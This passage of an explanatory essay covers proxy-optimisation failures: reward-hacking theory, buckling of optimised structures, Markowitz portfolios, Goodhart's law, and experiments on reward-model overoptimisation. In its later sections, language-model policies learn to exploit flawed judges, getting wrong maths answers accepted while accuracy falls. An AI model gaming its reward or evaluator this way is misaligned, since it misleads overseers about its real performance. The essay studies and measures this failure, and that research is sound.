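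One reader of the essay objected that the independence assumption leaves out the main reason to worry about proxies, which is that they behave differently in different domains, producing errors unlike independent noise. A smiling face usually indicates a happy person, but not in a world with more smiling dummies than people. An expert's opinion of a research proposal is usually informative, but not if the proposal contains extremely skilful manipulation.

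The essay concedes much of this. It describes independence as a strong assumption that real cases violate. Ambitious plans, for instance, tend to have larger effects and larger evaluation errors. In the discussion, its writers replied that they had set out to study the regressional effect, and that the extremal effect is probably more important overall. They thought it worth showing that optimisation can fail even if the error is independent of the true value. That is a reasonable defence of the theorem, but because the light-tailed result assumes independence, it offers little reassurance about a proxy whose accuracy changes from one domain to another.

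### Failing on familiar outputs

A proxy can also fail without any change of domain. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares two proxies for a system with five possible outputs:

| Output | How often the reference policy produces it | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
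| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A is accurate on common outputs and badly overrates the two rare ones. Proxy B is accurate on everything except the commonest output, which is worthless and gets 0.90. If the designer draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, the average true reward is as follows:

| n | With proxy A | With proxy B |
|---|---|---|
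| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.000 |

Optimising proxy A helps until it starts to find the rare outputs, which is the usual account of leaving the domain of validity. Optimisation does harm from the first step with proxy B, because it makes the most familiar output even more common.

Wahi also tried a restricted method, which can only tilt the probabilities along one fixed direction and by a limited amount. The restriction prevents the worst outcome with proxy A, where the true reward ends at 0.60, but doesn't help much with proxy B, where it ends at 0.04.

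The distance that a policy has moved from the reference policy also doesn't show how much damage the proxy can do. In another of Wahi's examples, the reference policy produces three outputs equally often, and the proxy overrates one of them by 1 point. A policy that produces this output 15% of the time has a KL divergence of 0.28 from the reference policy and an average overestimate of 0.15. A policy that produces it 40% of the time is much closer to the reference policy, with a KL divergence of 0.013, but its average overestimate is 0.40.

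The two failures differ in how easily a designer can find them. On the reference policy's outputs, proxy A's average score is within 0.01 of the average true reward, while proxy B's is too high by 0.44. Any competent check would expose proxy B, unless the judges also overrate output a. In that case proxy B will pass, and the designer will think it accurate on exactly the outputs where it is least accurate. A familiar output can therefore be outside the domain of validity, although a designer usually has better evidence about familiar outputs.

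### Whether any proxy is completely safe

Perhaps a designer could avoid all these problems by choosing a proxy that can never mislead. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy *unhackable* if raising it can never lower the true reward. More precisely, there must be no two policies such that the first has the higher proxy reward and the second has the higher true reward. (Ties are allowed.)

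Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because a higher score means at least one more of those two rooms is clean, which is enough to make up for a dirty kitchen.

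The robot can also ignore some differences in importance. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives each room 1 point is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, cleaning the other two rooms scores 2 points and cleaning the kitchen scores only 1, even though the other two rooms are worth just 2.5 together. In this example, omissions are harmless as long as the omitted details together matter no more than any single detail that the proxy includes.

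The safety of these proxies depends on the robot either always cleaning a given room or never cleaning it. Suppose that it can also act at random, and go back to the proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom. One policy always cleans the attic and nothing else, which gives a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom nine times out of ten, which gives a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.9. The proxy is now hackable, because the first policy has the higher proxy reward but the lower true reward.

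Skalse and colleagues prove that if the system can use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The argument is simplest for a system that can toss a coin at the start to choose a policy and then stick to it. Suppose that the proxy is unhackable and neither reward is constant. Some policy is then best by both rewards and some policy is worst by both, so we can rescale both rewards to give the best policy 1 and the worst 0. Suppose that another policy gets 0.6 from the proxy but has a true reward of 0.4. A coin toss between the best and worst policies gets 0.5 on both scales. The proxy ranks the other policy above the coin toss and the true reward ranks it below, so the proxy is hackable, which contradicts the assumption. To avoid such contradictions, every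 policy must get the same number from both rewards.

The result also holds for policies that choose each action based only on the current situation, though this is harder to prove. It still holds if the designer considers only policies that are nearly optimal by the proxy, or only policies that act almost without randomness. But if the designer considers a finite list of policies that don't all behave alike, there is always an unhackable proxy that isn't constant and ranks them differently from the true reward.

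This is a severe result, but the definition is very strict. A single pair of policies can make a proxy hackable, however unlikely the system is to find them and however small the loss. Skalse and colleagues point out that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change on the way, yet a clean-dishes proxy is hackable because there is a policy that solves climate change and leaves the dishes dirty. They emphasise that a hackable proxy need not lead to actual hacking. The theorem shows that a designer who simplifies the reward can't have a guarantee covering every possible change of policy, but it doesn't show that her system will get worse.

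Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues use a less demanding definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. They consider only proxies correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, and call such a proxy hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the reference policy. This comparison is usually closer to what a designer wants to know, and its result depends on how good the reference policy already is. By the same comparison, maximising happiness in Neth's example is a failure for the world that starts at (3, 3) but not for the one that starts at (2, 2), although both end up in the same state.

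## What happens when engineers and economists optimise idealised models?

Engineers and economists optimised idealised models long before anyone trained a reward model. Structural engineers have the clearest record of what can go wrong, because they can build the optimised design and load it until it breaks.

### The lightest tube

An empty drinks can pressed from above holds a surprising weight, then crumples all at once. Bushnell (1981), in *Buckling of Shells*, explains this crumpling, called *buckling*, in terms of energy. A thin wall is typically several orders of magnitude stiffer against compression along its surface than against bending, so it can store a lot of energy while hardly changing shape. When that energy turns into bending, the wall has to bend a long way to absorb it.

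Engineers usually start with an idealisation, calculating the buckling load of a perfectly shaped structure, such as an exactly round tube with the load exactly in the middle. If a perfect tube has radius r and wall thickness t, its wall wrinkles at a stress of about

0.6 × Et/r,

where E is the stiffness of the material. A long tube can also bow sideways as a whole, like a ruler pressed between two hands. This happens at a load of π²EI/L², where L is the length and I = πr³t is the cross-section's resistance to bending.

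Suppose a designer is making an aluminium tube 2 metres long, and her weight limit allows 100 square millimetres of metal in its cross-section. She can choose only the radius, and a wider tube has a thinner wall.

| Radius | Wall thickness | Load at which the tube bows | Load at which the wall wrinkles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 mm | 0.40 mm | 14 kN | 42 kN |
| 53 mm | 0.30 mm | 24 kN | 24 kN |
| 70 mm | 0.23 mm | 42 kN | 14 kN |

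The tube fails at the lower of the two loads, so the best radius is 53 mm, where they are equal. At any other radius she has strength to spare against one kind of buckling and can trade it for strength against the other. Optimising a more complicated structure tends to have the same effect, because it removes material wherever there is strength to spare. Peek and Triantafyllidis note in *Worst Shapes of Imperfections for Space Trusses with Many Simultaneously Buckling Members* that in optimised trusses (frameworks of bars), many bars often reach their buckling loads together.

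### What a small flaw costs

Real tubes have dents and uneven walls. The Dutch engineer Warner Koiter worked out how much strength such flaws cost in his thesis of 1945, though English readers had to wait more than twenty years for a translation. In the notation of Ferrari and Sigmund (2025), in *Optimization of the initial post-buckling response of trusses and frames*, a structure that buckles equally easily in either direction supports a load of

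λ = 1 + βξ² − Δ/ξ,

where λ is a fraction of the perfect structure's buckling load, ξ is the size of the buckle and Δ is the size of the flaw. The coefficient β describes what happens after buckling. If it is positive, the structure can carry more load once it has buckled, as a flat plate can. If it is negative, the structure can carry less.

When β is negative, the load on a flawed structure rises to a maximum at ξ³ = −Δ/(2β), and then the structure collapses. Substituting this value into the equation gives Koiter's law:

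maximum load = 1 − 3(−β/4)^(1/3) × Δ^(2/3).

Take β = −1, with flaws measured in wall thicknesses. The lost strength is then 1.89 × Δ^(2/3).

| Flaw, as a share of the wall thickness | Strength, as a share of the perfect structure's |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 59% |

Under Koiter's law, making the flaw ten times smaller makes the loss only 4.6 times smaller, so even careful manufacturing leaves a noticeable loss. The law also gives a domain of validity for the assumption of perfect shape. A designer who can tolerate a 10% loss can make that assumption only if the flaws are below about 1.2% of the wall thickness. For a wall 0.30 mm thick, that is less than 0.004 mm.

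This calculation assumes that only one kind of buckling occurs at the lowest load. When two kinds coincide, each can make the other worse. Wrinkles make the wall less stiff, so the tube bows at a lower load, and bowing squeezes one side of the tube harder, which deepens the wrinkles there. Bushnell describes the engineer van der Neut's analysis of a column built from two flat plates held apart by idealised webs. Each plate can carry extra load after it wrinkles, though with only about 41% of its original stiffness. Van der Neut proved that the column can nevertheless collapse suddenly if the wrinkling and bowing loads are close together.

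Corrections based on Koiter's theory can also become unreliable here. Peek and Triantafyllidis used the theory to study trusses in which many bars buckle at once. As the load at which single bars buckle approached the load at which the whole truss buckles, the calculated sensitivity to flaws went to infinity. Real losses of strength are finite, so they concluded that the range of flaws for which their analysis holds must shrink to zero. An optimiser that makes these loads equal therefore produces a design for which the idealisation is inaccurate and a standard correction also fails.

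### Does optimisation always produce fragile structures?

Michael Thompson, an engineer at University College London, argued in *Optimization as a Generator of Structural Instability* (1972) that optimisation leads almost inevitably to structures that fail in this sudden way. He and Giles Hunt developed this argument in *Dangers of Structural Optimization* (1974).

There is good evidence for the mechanism. Bushnell reports that Thompson and Lewis calculated the best designs for van der Neut's column and found that the greatest load it could carry fell steeply as the flaws grew. Thompson, Tulk and Walker also tested plastic panels. They heated the panels, loaded them and let them cool, which froze in flaws of a chosen shape. The panels were most sensitive to flaws when the loads for the two kinds of buckling coincided.

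Bushnell finds a similar pattern in shells more generally. Design changes that raise a perfect shell's buckling load without adding material tend to make the real shell more sensitive to flaws. For example, putting a cylinder's stiffening ribs on the outside instead of the inside can raise its calculated buckling load, but at many cylinder lengths the greater sensitivity counteracts this advantage.

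"Almost inevitably" still seems too strong. Crawford and Hedgepeth, whose work Bushnell also reviews, calculated the best designs for lattice columns and sandwich panels with slightly wavy members. They concluded that engineers lose little by making the two buckling loads equal, as is usual, although Bushnell adds that designs still need a safety margin for unknown flaws. Ohsaki and Ikeda (2007), in *Stability and Optimization of Structures*, warn that optimisation often makes structures more sensitive to flaws, but they also present an optimised truss dome that is less sensitive than a non-optimal one.

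A structure that is sensitive to flaws can still be stronger than the alternatives, depending on how much strength the flaws remove. Suppose tests show that the aluminium tubes wrinkle at half the calculated load, while the bowing load is unchanged. The 53 mm tube then fails at 12 kN and the 40 mm tube still fails at 14 kN, so the 53 mm tube is slightly weaker, although it was calculated to be about 70% stronger. If flaws had removed only a fifth of the wrinkling load, the 53 mm tube would have failed at 19 kN and still been the better choice.

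### Measured strengths and a famous collapse

Engineers have measured large losses of strength in real cylinders. Peek and Triantafyllidis note that flaws can reduce the load a cylinder carries along its length by a factor of five or more. Bushnell shows that the gap between theory and tests widens as the wall gets thinner relative to the radius, because the same manufacturing method then leaves flaws that are larger relative to the wall's thickness. These cylinders are sensitive to flaws even without optimisation, because a perfect cylinder compressed along its length can buckle in many different ways at the same load.

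The exhibition dome in Bucharest is a famous example outside the laboratory. It was a lattice of steel tubes spanning 93 metres, and it collapsed in a snowstorm in 1963, seventeen months after completion. Peek and Triantafyllidis give the load at failure as about 40% of the theoretical buckling load for a perfect dome.

There is no sign that anyone formally optimised the dome, so it is not good evidence for Thompson. Papadopoulos and LoRicco (2006), in *Symmetry-Adapted Computation*, call it "daringly light" and describe a different problem. The designers had no computational tools for simulating the lattice, so they modelled it as an imaginary continuous shell about 3 mm thick. The dome collapsed under about 200 tons of snow, which lay mostly along five radial lines and weighed only 30% of the uneven snow load in the design.

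Wright (1965), in *Membrane Forces and Buckling in Reticulated Shells*, calculated a buckling load only about a fifth of what the designers had expected, and within 10% of the load at which the dome failed. (The figures of 40%, 30% and a fifth compare different quantities, so they don't conflict.) If Wright's analysis is right, a better model would have exposed most of the weakness before anyone built the dome. The collapse is therefore better evidence that unchecked idealisations are dangerous than that optimisation is.

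Bushnell has a better example of what optimisation adds, though it is a calculation, not a test. An optimisation program searched for the lightest ring-stiffened cylinder that would withstand an external pressure of 12.55 megapascals, using simple formulas for several kinds of buckling. The resulting design was exactly at the limit for four of them. A more accurate analysis, still assuming a perfect cylinder, found that it would buckle at 11.35 megapascals, about 10% below the required pressure, in a pattern that the simple formulas had not identified as critical.

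### Putting the flaws back

The simplest remedy is to correct the model before searching. If the designer halves the calculated wrinkling load first, the best radius becomes 44 mm and the tube carries 17 kN. If she had chosen the 53 mm tube first and then corrected the prediction, she would only have learned that it carries 12 kN.

In the corrected design, the perfect-tube formulas give a load of 17 kN for bowing and 34 kN for wrinkling. Thompson and Lewis found a similar shift towards designs that bow before their plates wrinkle in van der Neut's column when the flaws were very small. With larger flaws the best design can shift the other way, so a designer needs to know roughly how large the flaws will be.

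Ferrari and Sigmund added the missing behaviour, buckling, to the optimisation. In one example, a program distributed a fixed amount of material among 1,504 possible bars to make a column as stiff as possible. With no requirement on buckling, it produced a truss that buckled at about 15% of the starting design's load. They then required at least twice the starting design's buckling load, and the new truss met this requirement exactly. But when they simulated this truss with a small sideways force, a thousandth of the main load, it failed at 88% of its predicted buckling load.

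The remedy was to constrain the slope and curvature (β in Koiter's law) of the load just after buckling. The program still maximised stiffness, but the constraints ruled out any design whose load would drop as soon as it buckled. The new truss's predicted buckling load was nearly four times the starting design's, and in the same simulation the truss carried more than predicted. However, it deflected about 20% more under load than the stiffest truss.

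This convincingly shows that the method can work, though it is less clear why it did. The curvatures that Ferrari and Sigmund report for their final columns are smaller than the minimum they say they imposed, so it is hard to tell how much each constraint contributed. They also point out that an ordinary buckling requirement, without the new constraints, can make some lattices more sensitive to flaws.

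### Portfolios built from estimated returns

Investors face a different problem when they use Harry Markowitz's 1952 method to choose a portfolio. The method finds the best trade-off between expected return and risk, given each asset's expected return and variance and the correlations between the assets. Nobody knows these numbers, so investors estimate them from past returns. In its basic form, the method treats the estimates as exact, an idealisation much like assuming a perfect shape.

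Suppose that shares A and B both really return 0.5% a month more than cash, with a standard deviation of 5% and a correlation of 0.9. The best portfolio holds equal amounts of each. After ten years of data, the standard error of the difference between their average returns is

5% × √(2(1 − 0.9)/120) ≈ 0.2%.

Estimates of 0.7% for A and 0.5% for B would therefore be unremarkable. When two shares are equally risky, Markowitz's method holds them in proportion to r_A − ρr_B and r_B − ρr_A, where r_A and r_B are the estimated returns and ρ is the correlation. Here that means investing 208% of the money in A, with the extra 108% raised by borrowing B shares and selling them.

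The usual way to compare portfolios is the *Sharpe ratio*, the average return above cash divided by its standard deviation.

| Portfolio | Predicted monthly Sharpe ratio | True monthly Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Markowitz (208% A, −108% B) | 0.152 | 0.083 |
| Only A | 0.140 | 0.100 |
| Equal amounts | 0.123 | 0.103 |

The predicted order is the exact reverse of the true order. In *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma* (1989), Richard Michaud called portfolio optimisers "estimation-error maximizers" because they put the most money into assets with high estimated returns and low estimated risks, and those estimates are the most likely to be wrong.

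DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, tested how much this matters by comparing equal division of the money with 14 other methods of choosing a portfolio, on seven datasets. None was consistently better than equal division. For American shares grouped by sector, the Markowitz portfolio had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.38 when they calculated it with hindsight from the whole period, but 0.08 when they used only the data available at each date. Equal division had a ratio of 0.19. They estimated that, for returns resembling those of the American stock market, the basic Markowitz method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal division with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50.

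Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010) replied in *In Defense of Optimization* that such comparisons rely on short samples, which give implausible estimates of expected returns. With longer samples, or even simple but plausible assumptions about returns, they found that optimised portfolios did better than equally weighted ones. This is a fair defence of optimisation with better inputs, but it doesn't justify assuming that the estimates are exact.

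The failure comes mainly from selecting noise, which is the regressional effect. Holding a lot of share A doesn't change how A or B behaves, and another ten years of data might well favour B. (Expected returns can also change over time, which is a separate problem.) However, noise does more damage here than when a designer picks the highest-scoring option, because the investor takes on extra risk to exploit a difference that isn't there. As a result, she does worse than if she had ignored the estimates.

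Investors can reduce the damage by making the optimiser less responsive to the estimates. If the investor moves the two estimates halfway towards their average, to 0.65% and 0.55%, the holdings become 129% and −29%. If she rules out short selling (borrowing shares to sell), she holds only A and gets nearly the same true Sharpe ratio as she would from holding equal amounts of both. This restriction improves the result even though it makes the model less realistic, since real investors can sell short.

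### When people respond to the policy

Unlike engineers and small investors, governments and central banks often act on models of people who notice what they are doing.

Charles Goodhart was an adviser at the Bank of England when he wrote *Problems of Monetary Management* (1975). Economists had found an apparently stable relation in British data between the amount of money, national income and interest rates. If the relation held, the Bank could raise interest rates by a calculated amount to slow the growth of money. In 1971 the authorities abolished their ceilings on bank lending and planned to rely more on interest rates.

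Broad money, which includes most bank deposits, then grew much faster than the equations predicted. Banks competed for deposits by offering higher interest, so a general rise in rates no longer made deposits less attractive. At times a company could borrow from one bank and deposit the money at another for a profit, which added to the money supply without increasing spending. Goodhart concluded that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...".

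The episode isn't a clean test of his claim, because the reform changed the rules for banks at the same time as the Bank changed its use of the relation. The corset, a scheme introduced at the end of 1973, provides better evidence. Under it, the Bank periodically penalised banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast. Banks responded by arranging for some customers to lend to others through bills that didn't count as deposits. The measure grew more slowly, but much of the lending continued. After the authorities abolished the corset in 1980, much of this business returned to the banks, and broad money rose by about 5% in one month.

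In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas explained why such relations break down. The equations in an economic model summarise people's decisions, and those decisions depend partly on what people expect the government to do. If the government adopts a new policy, people's expectations change, and so do the equations that the government used to choose the policy. Economists now call this argument the *Lucas critique*.

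Suppose that unemployment, in per cent, is really

5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

If inflation has varied around 2% for years and people expect 2%, an economist who plots the data will find that unemployment is 6 − 0.5 × inflation. This equation is accurate for the past. A government that wants 3% unemployment will choose 6% inflation, and at first this will work. Once people come to expect 6%, unemployment will return to 5%, but inflation will still be 6%. To get back to 3% unemployment, the government would have to raise inflation to 10%, and then to 14% once people expected 10%.

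Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had made this prediction in the late 1960s. Between 1965 and 1975, American inflation rose from under 2% to about 9%, while unemployment rose from 4.5% to 8.5% instead of falling. The oil shock of 1973 caused part of this, so the figures can't be used to determine how much of the breakdown was due to expectations. They are still enough to show that policymakers could not safely rely on the old relation.

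Lucas also concluded that a model's success at short-term forecasting is no evidence that it can be used to compare policies. He proposed modelling people's decisions in terms of things that policy doesn't change, such as their tastes and the available technology. Economists have built many models of this kind, with mixed results. In *Monetary Policy Shifts and the Stability of Monetary Policy Models*, Estrella and Fuhrer (2003) found that some models with explicit expectations were less stable across changes of policy than older models without them. Many central banks dealt with the trouble with monetary targets more practically, by dropping them and, from the 1990s, targeting inflation directly, which is much closer to what they care about.

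### Why some failures were easier to repair

| | What failed | Was the limit knowable beforehand? | What repaired it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin-walled structures | The assumption of perfect shape, which was worst for the designs that looked best | Yes, from tests, and from Koiter's theory once engineers knew of it | Strength reductions based on tests, and constraints on behaviour after buckling |
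| Portfolios | The assumption that estimated returns were exact | Yes, from the standard errors | Less responsive estimates, limits on holdings, or equal amounts |
| Money and inflation | The assumption that people would go on behaving as before | Partly. Theory gave the direction of the change, but not its size or timing | A target closer to the true objective, and models of expectations |

Engineers were in the best position because they could measure the flaws without waiting for a collapse, and could test the design the search had chosen. They still use the perfect-shape calculation, with a correction. Their failure was extremal, and fixing it meant finding out how the error grows in the region the optimiser moves into.

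Investors can calculate the typical size of their errors in advance, so they can search for a portfolio more cautiously. They can't correct individual errors, because they don't know which estimates are too high. Testing the chosen portfolio on new data would reveal that it performs worse than estimated, but such data arrive only one month at a time.

The central banks' problem was harder because the evidence they needed did not exist until they acted. British data from before 1971 could not have shown how banks would compete under the new rules. Someone might have predicted their behaviour by asking what would be profitable for a bank, and a trial would have revealed some of it. But banks take time to find ways round a rule, so even a successful trial could have ended before the relation broke down.

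## What do experiments show about where learned rewards fail?

Unlike central banks, AI researchers can repeat a trial many times, with more optimisation pressure each time. But paying people to judge thousands of new answers at every level of pressure is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of people. The experiment is old by the standards of the field, but a lot of later work builds on it.

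### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which they called the *gold* model, as a stand-in for people. A policy based on OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote pairs of answers to written instructions, and the gold model picked the better answer in each pair. They used up to 90,000 of these comparisons to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept another 10,000 to test them. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, and used the gold model only to score the results.

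They optimised in two ways, by keeping the highest-scoring of n answers (*best-of-n*), with n as high as 60,000, and by training the policy on the proxy's scores (*reinforcement learning*). For both methods they recorded d, the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. For best-of-n this follows directly from n, because

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

where log is the natural logarithm. Keeping the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL divergence of 5.9, so d is about 2.4.

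With both methods the gold score rose and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Two formulas fitted the gold score R well:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The reference policy scores zero on this scale, and one unit is a standard deviation of the gold scores. A larger α means a faster rise, and a larger β means an earlier and steeper fall. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They note that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails at d = 0, because its slope there is infinite.

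### Where the curves peak

A curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α/2β,

where the gold score is α²/4β. For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at

d = e^(α/β − 1),

where the gold score is βd.

Gao and colleagues plot their coefficients without printing the values, so the numbers here are only an illustration. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve looks like this:

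| Answers drawn (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

This curve is so flat near its peak that the best of 100 answers gives 94% of the greatest possible gain. The gold score would return to zero only at d = 5, which takes about 200 billion answers. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit. In these experiments, its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, its gold score peaks at a KL divergence of about 20 and returns to zero at about 148.

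The peak is not the edge of the domain of validity. Suppose that in the best-of-n example the proxy score rises as 1.2d. The average proxy error is then

1.2d − d(1 − 0.2d) = 0.2d + 0.2d².

For a designer with a tolerance of 0.5, the proxy reward leaves its domain of validity at d = 1.16, or about 9 answers, but the gold score keeps improving until about 1,400 answers.

Gao and colleagues interpret the two parts of this error using Manheim and Garrabrant's categories. They attribute the part proportional to d to noise (the regressional effect), and most of the β term to answers unlike those the proxy had learned from (the extremal effect). They argue that independent, normally distributed noise could never make the gold score fall. This interpretation is plausible, but they infer it from the shape of the curve and don't identify which answers caused the fall.

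### What moves the peak

Larger proxies can withstand more optimisation. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every proxy size, while β fell as the proxy grew. Since β is in the exponent of the formula for the peak's location, a small change in β moves the peak a long way. If α is 1, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.35 doubles the KL divergence at the peak, from 20 to 41. The coefficients changed smoothly enough with size that Gao and colleagues could predict a proxy's peak gold score from its number of parameters.

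Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a similar benefit from size with newer models. They trained policies to write stories, using language models to judge which of two stories was better. A judge with 32 billion parameters provided the gold ratings. When judges with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters gave verdicts without first writing out their reasoning, a policy with 4 billion parameters reached peak Elo ratings of 1,488, 1,549 and 1,719 respectively. Among judges that wrote out their reasoning first, however, the one with 8 billion parameters did slightly better than the one with 14 billion.

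Gao and colleagues found no simple formula relating α and β to the amount of data. In their experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons helped, but training four times on the same comparisons did not.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one for the best achievable gain. In their model, each possible answer has a normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to a given question. They prove that no policy trained on M comparisons, with a KL divergence of at most K, can gain more than

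σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The bound has this form because the best of k normally distributed values is typically about √(2 log k) standard deviations above the average, and a policy can benefit only from answers that the comparisons give information about. If p is 0.01 and K is large, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the bound only from 3.3σ to 4.5σ.

They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they found the highest gold score at any n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57% for a straight line in M. A straight line in log M did almost as well, and the exact form is hard to identify because the function grows so slowly. They enlarged the dataset by adding questions, each with 300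 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered only two questions. Part of the benefit of more data may therefore come from the greater variety of questions. They did not train a policy by reinforcement learning or use human judgements.

### Does d measure distance or effort?

A designer can estimate d during real training, just as the physicist can measure the slope of a ramp. But she can't work out where the peak is, because α and β come from gold scores, which she doesn't have. She wouldn't need them if policies always started to get worse at about the same distance from the reference policy.

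Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to damage it. At the same KL divergence, one method's gold score can be past its peak while the other's is still rising. The two methods look more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reaches a higher peak.

KL divergence also counts harmless changes. Suppose the reference policy begins one answer in 1,000 with "Good morning", and a new policy always begins this way but then continues as the reference policy would. The new policy's KL divergence from the reference is log 1,000, or 6.9. That is larger than the divergence from picking the best of 1,000 answers, yet the new policy's answers may be no worse than the reference policy's.

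Conversely, a model can get much worse while its KL divergence stays small. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained on legal questions with a hand-written reward. Between steps 15 and 45 of training, its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%, while the logged KL divergence stayed below 0.01. For comparison, keeping the better of two answers gives a KL divergence of 0.19. The sample is small, but the fall was probably real, because accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions was 43 percentage points below its starting level by the end of training. The KL figure is less certain, because training software often averages KL divergence over the words of an answer. If it did so here, the figure for whole answers would be much larger.

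So d seems to measure effort within one method, and only loosely measures departure from the domain. It can still be useful when the method and reward model are fixed. For example, Gao and colleagues' policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. But the number of training steps may be a poor substitute for d. When Raychev and colleagues used a judge that reasoned before judging, the ratings of their two smallest policies peaked near the end of about 460 steps, while those of the largest policy peaked around step 130.

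### Rises without falls, and falls without rises

In 2024, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* extended the result to methods that train a policy directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these policies well, with GPT-4's judgements as the gold score. A quadratic in d, like the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well, so the data did not show which formula was right.

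*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same rise and fall in models trained to satisfy a written list of criteria for each question. A cheap language model checked the criteria during training. Every 20 steps, a stronger model that cost about 20 times as much graded the policy's answers to a separate set of questions. For a policy with 8 billion parameters trained on medicine, both judges' scores rose until about step 240. The stronger judge's score then fell from 31% to about 28%, while the cheap judge's score rose to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell much further, from a peak of 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in either judge could not make the two scores diverge, though errors that change with the policy could.

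Other experiments do not fit the pattern. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies on school mathematics problems, rewarding them when a language model judged an answer correct without seeing the right one. The results for the smaller policy, with half a billion parameters, included these:

| Judge | Judge's AUC at the start | Answers accepted, start to step 150 | Answers correct, start to step 150 |
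|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 1 billion parameters | 0.76 | 62% to 100% | 33% to 2% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 0.74 | 68% to 100% | 33% to 9% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 0.76 | 60% to 91% | 33% to 11% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 0.84 | 57% to 91% | 33% to 25% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.89 | 47% to 58% | 33% to 33% |

(The AUC is the chance that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

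None of the 12 combinations of policy and judge improved accuracy by more than 4 percentage points at any stage, about the size of the sampling error. To find out whether the judges were responsible, Wang also trained both policies on the true answers. The larger policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved by about 5 points, so the judges do seem to be responsible for its lack of progress. The smaller one showed no clear improvement even then, so its lack of an early rise is weak evidence about the judges. Its later collapse under the weaker judges is still striking.

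The wrong answers that the judges accepted often contained ordinary mistakes. In one that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter 8 and Quincy 28, and the policy wrongly adds them up to 31. The judges had accepted many wrong answers from the start. At a threshold that accepted 80% of correct answers, they also accepted 16% to 56% of wrong ones. This resembles Wahi's proxy B, which overrated a common output.

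An imperfect proxy doesn't always produce the same curve, as Wahi also points out, citing work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) on methods such as best-of-n. Depending on the conditions, the true reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the beginning, or fall and then recover. Gao and colleagues' curves describe one kind of case well, but a designer can't assume that hers is of that kind.

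### Would held-out accuracy have predicted the failure?

Designers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons held out from training. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with equal error on held-out comparisons would be equally robust, regardless of their size or amount of training data, but found only weak evidence for this.

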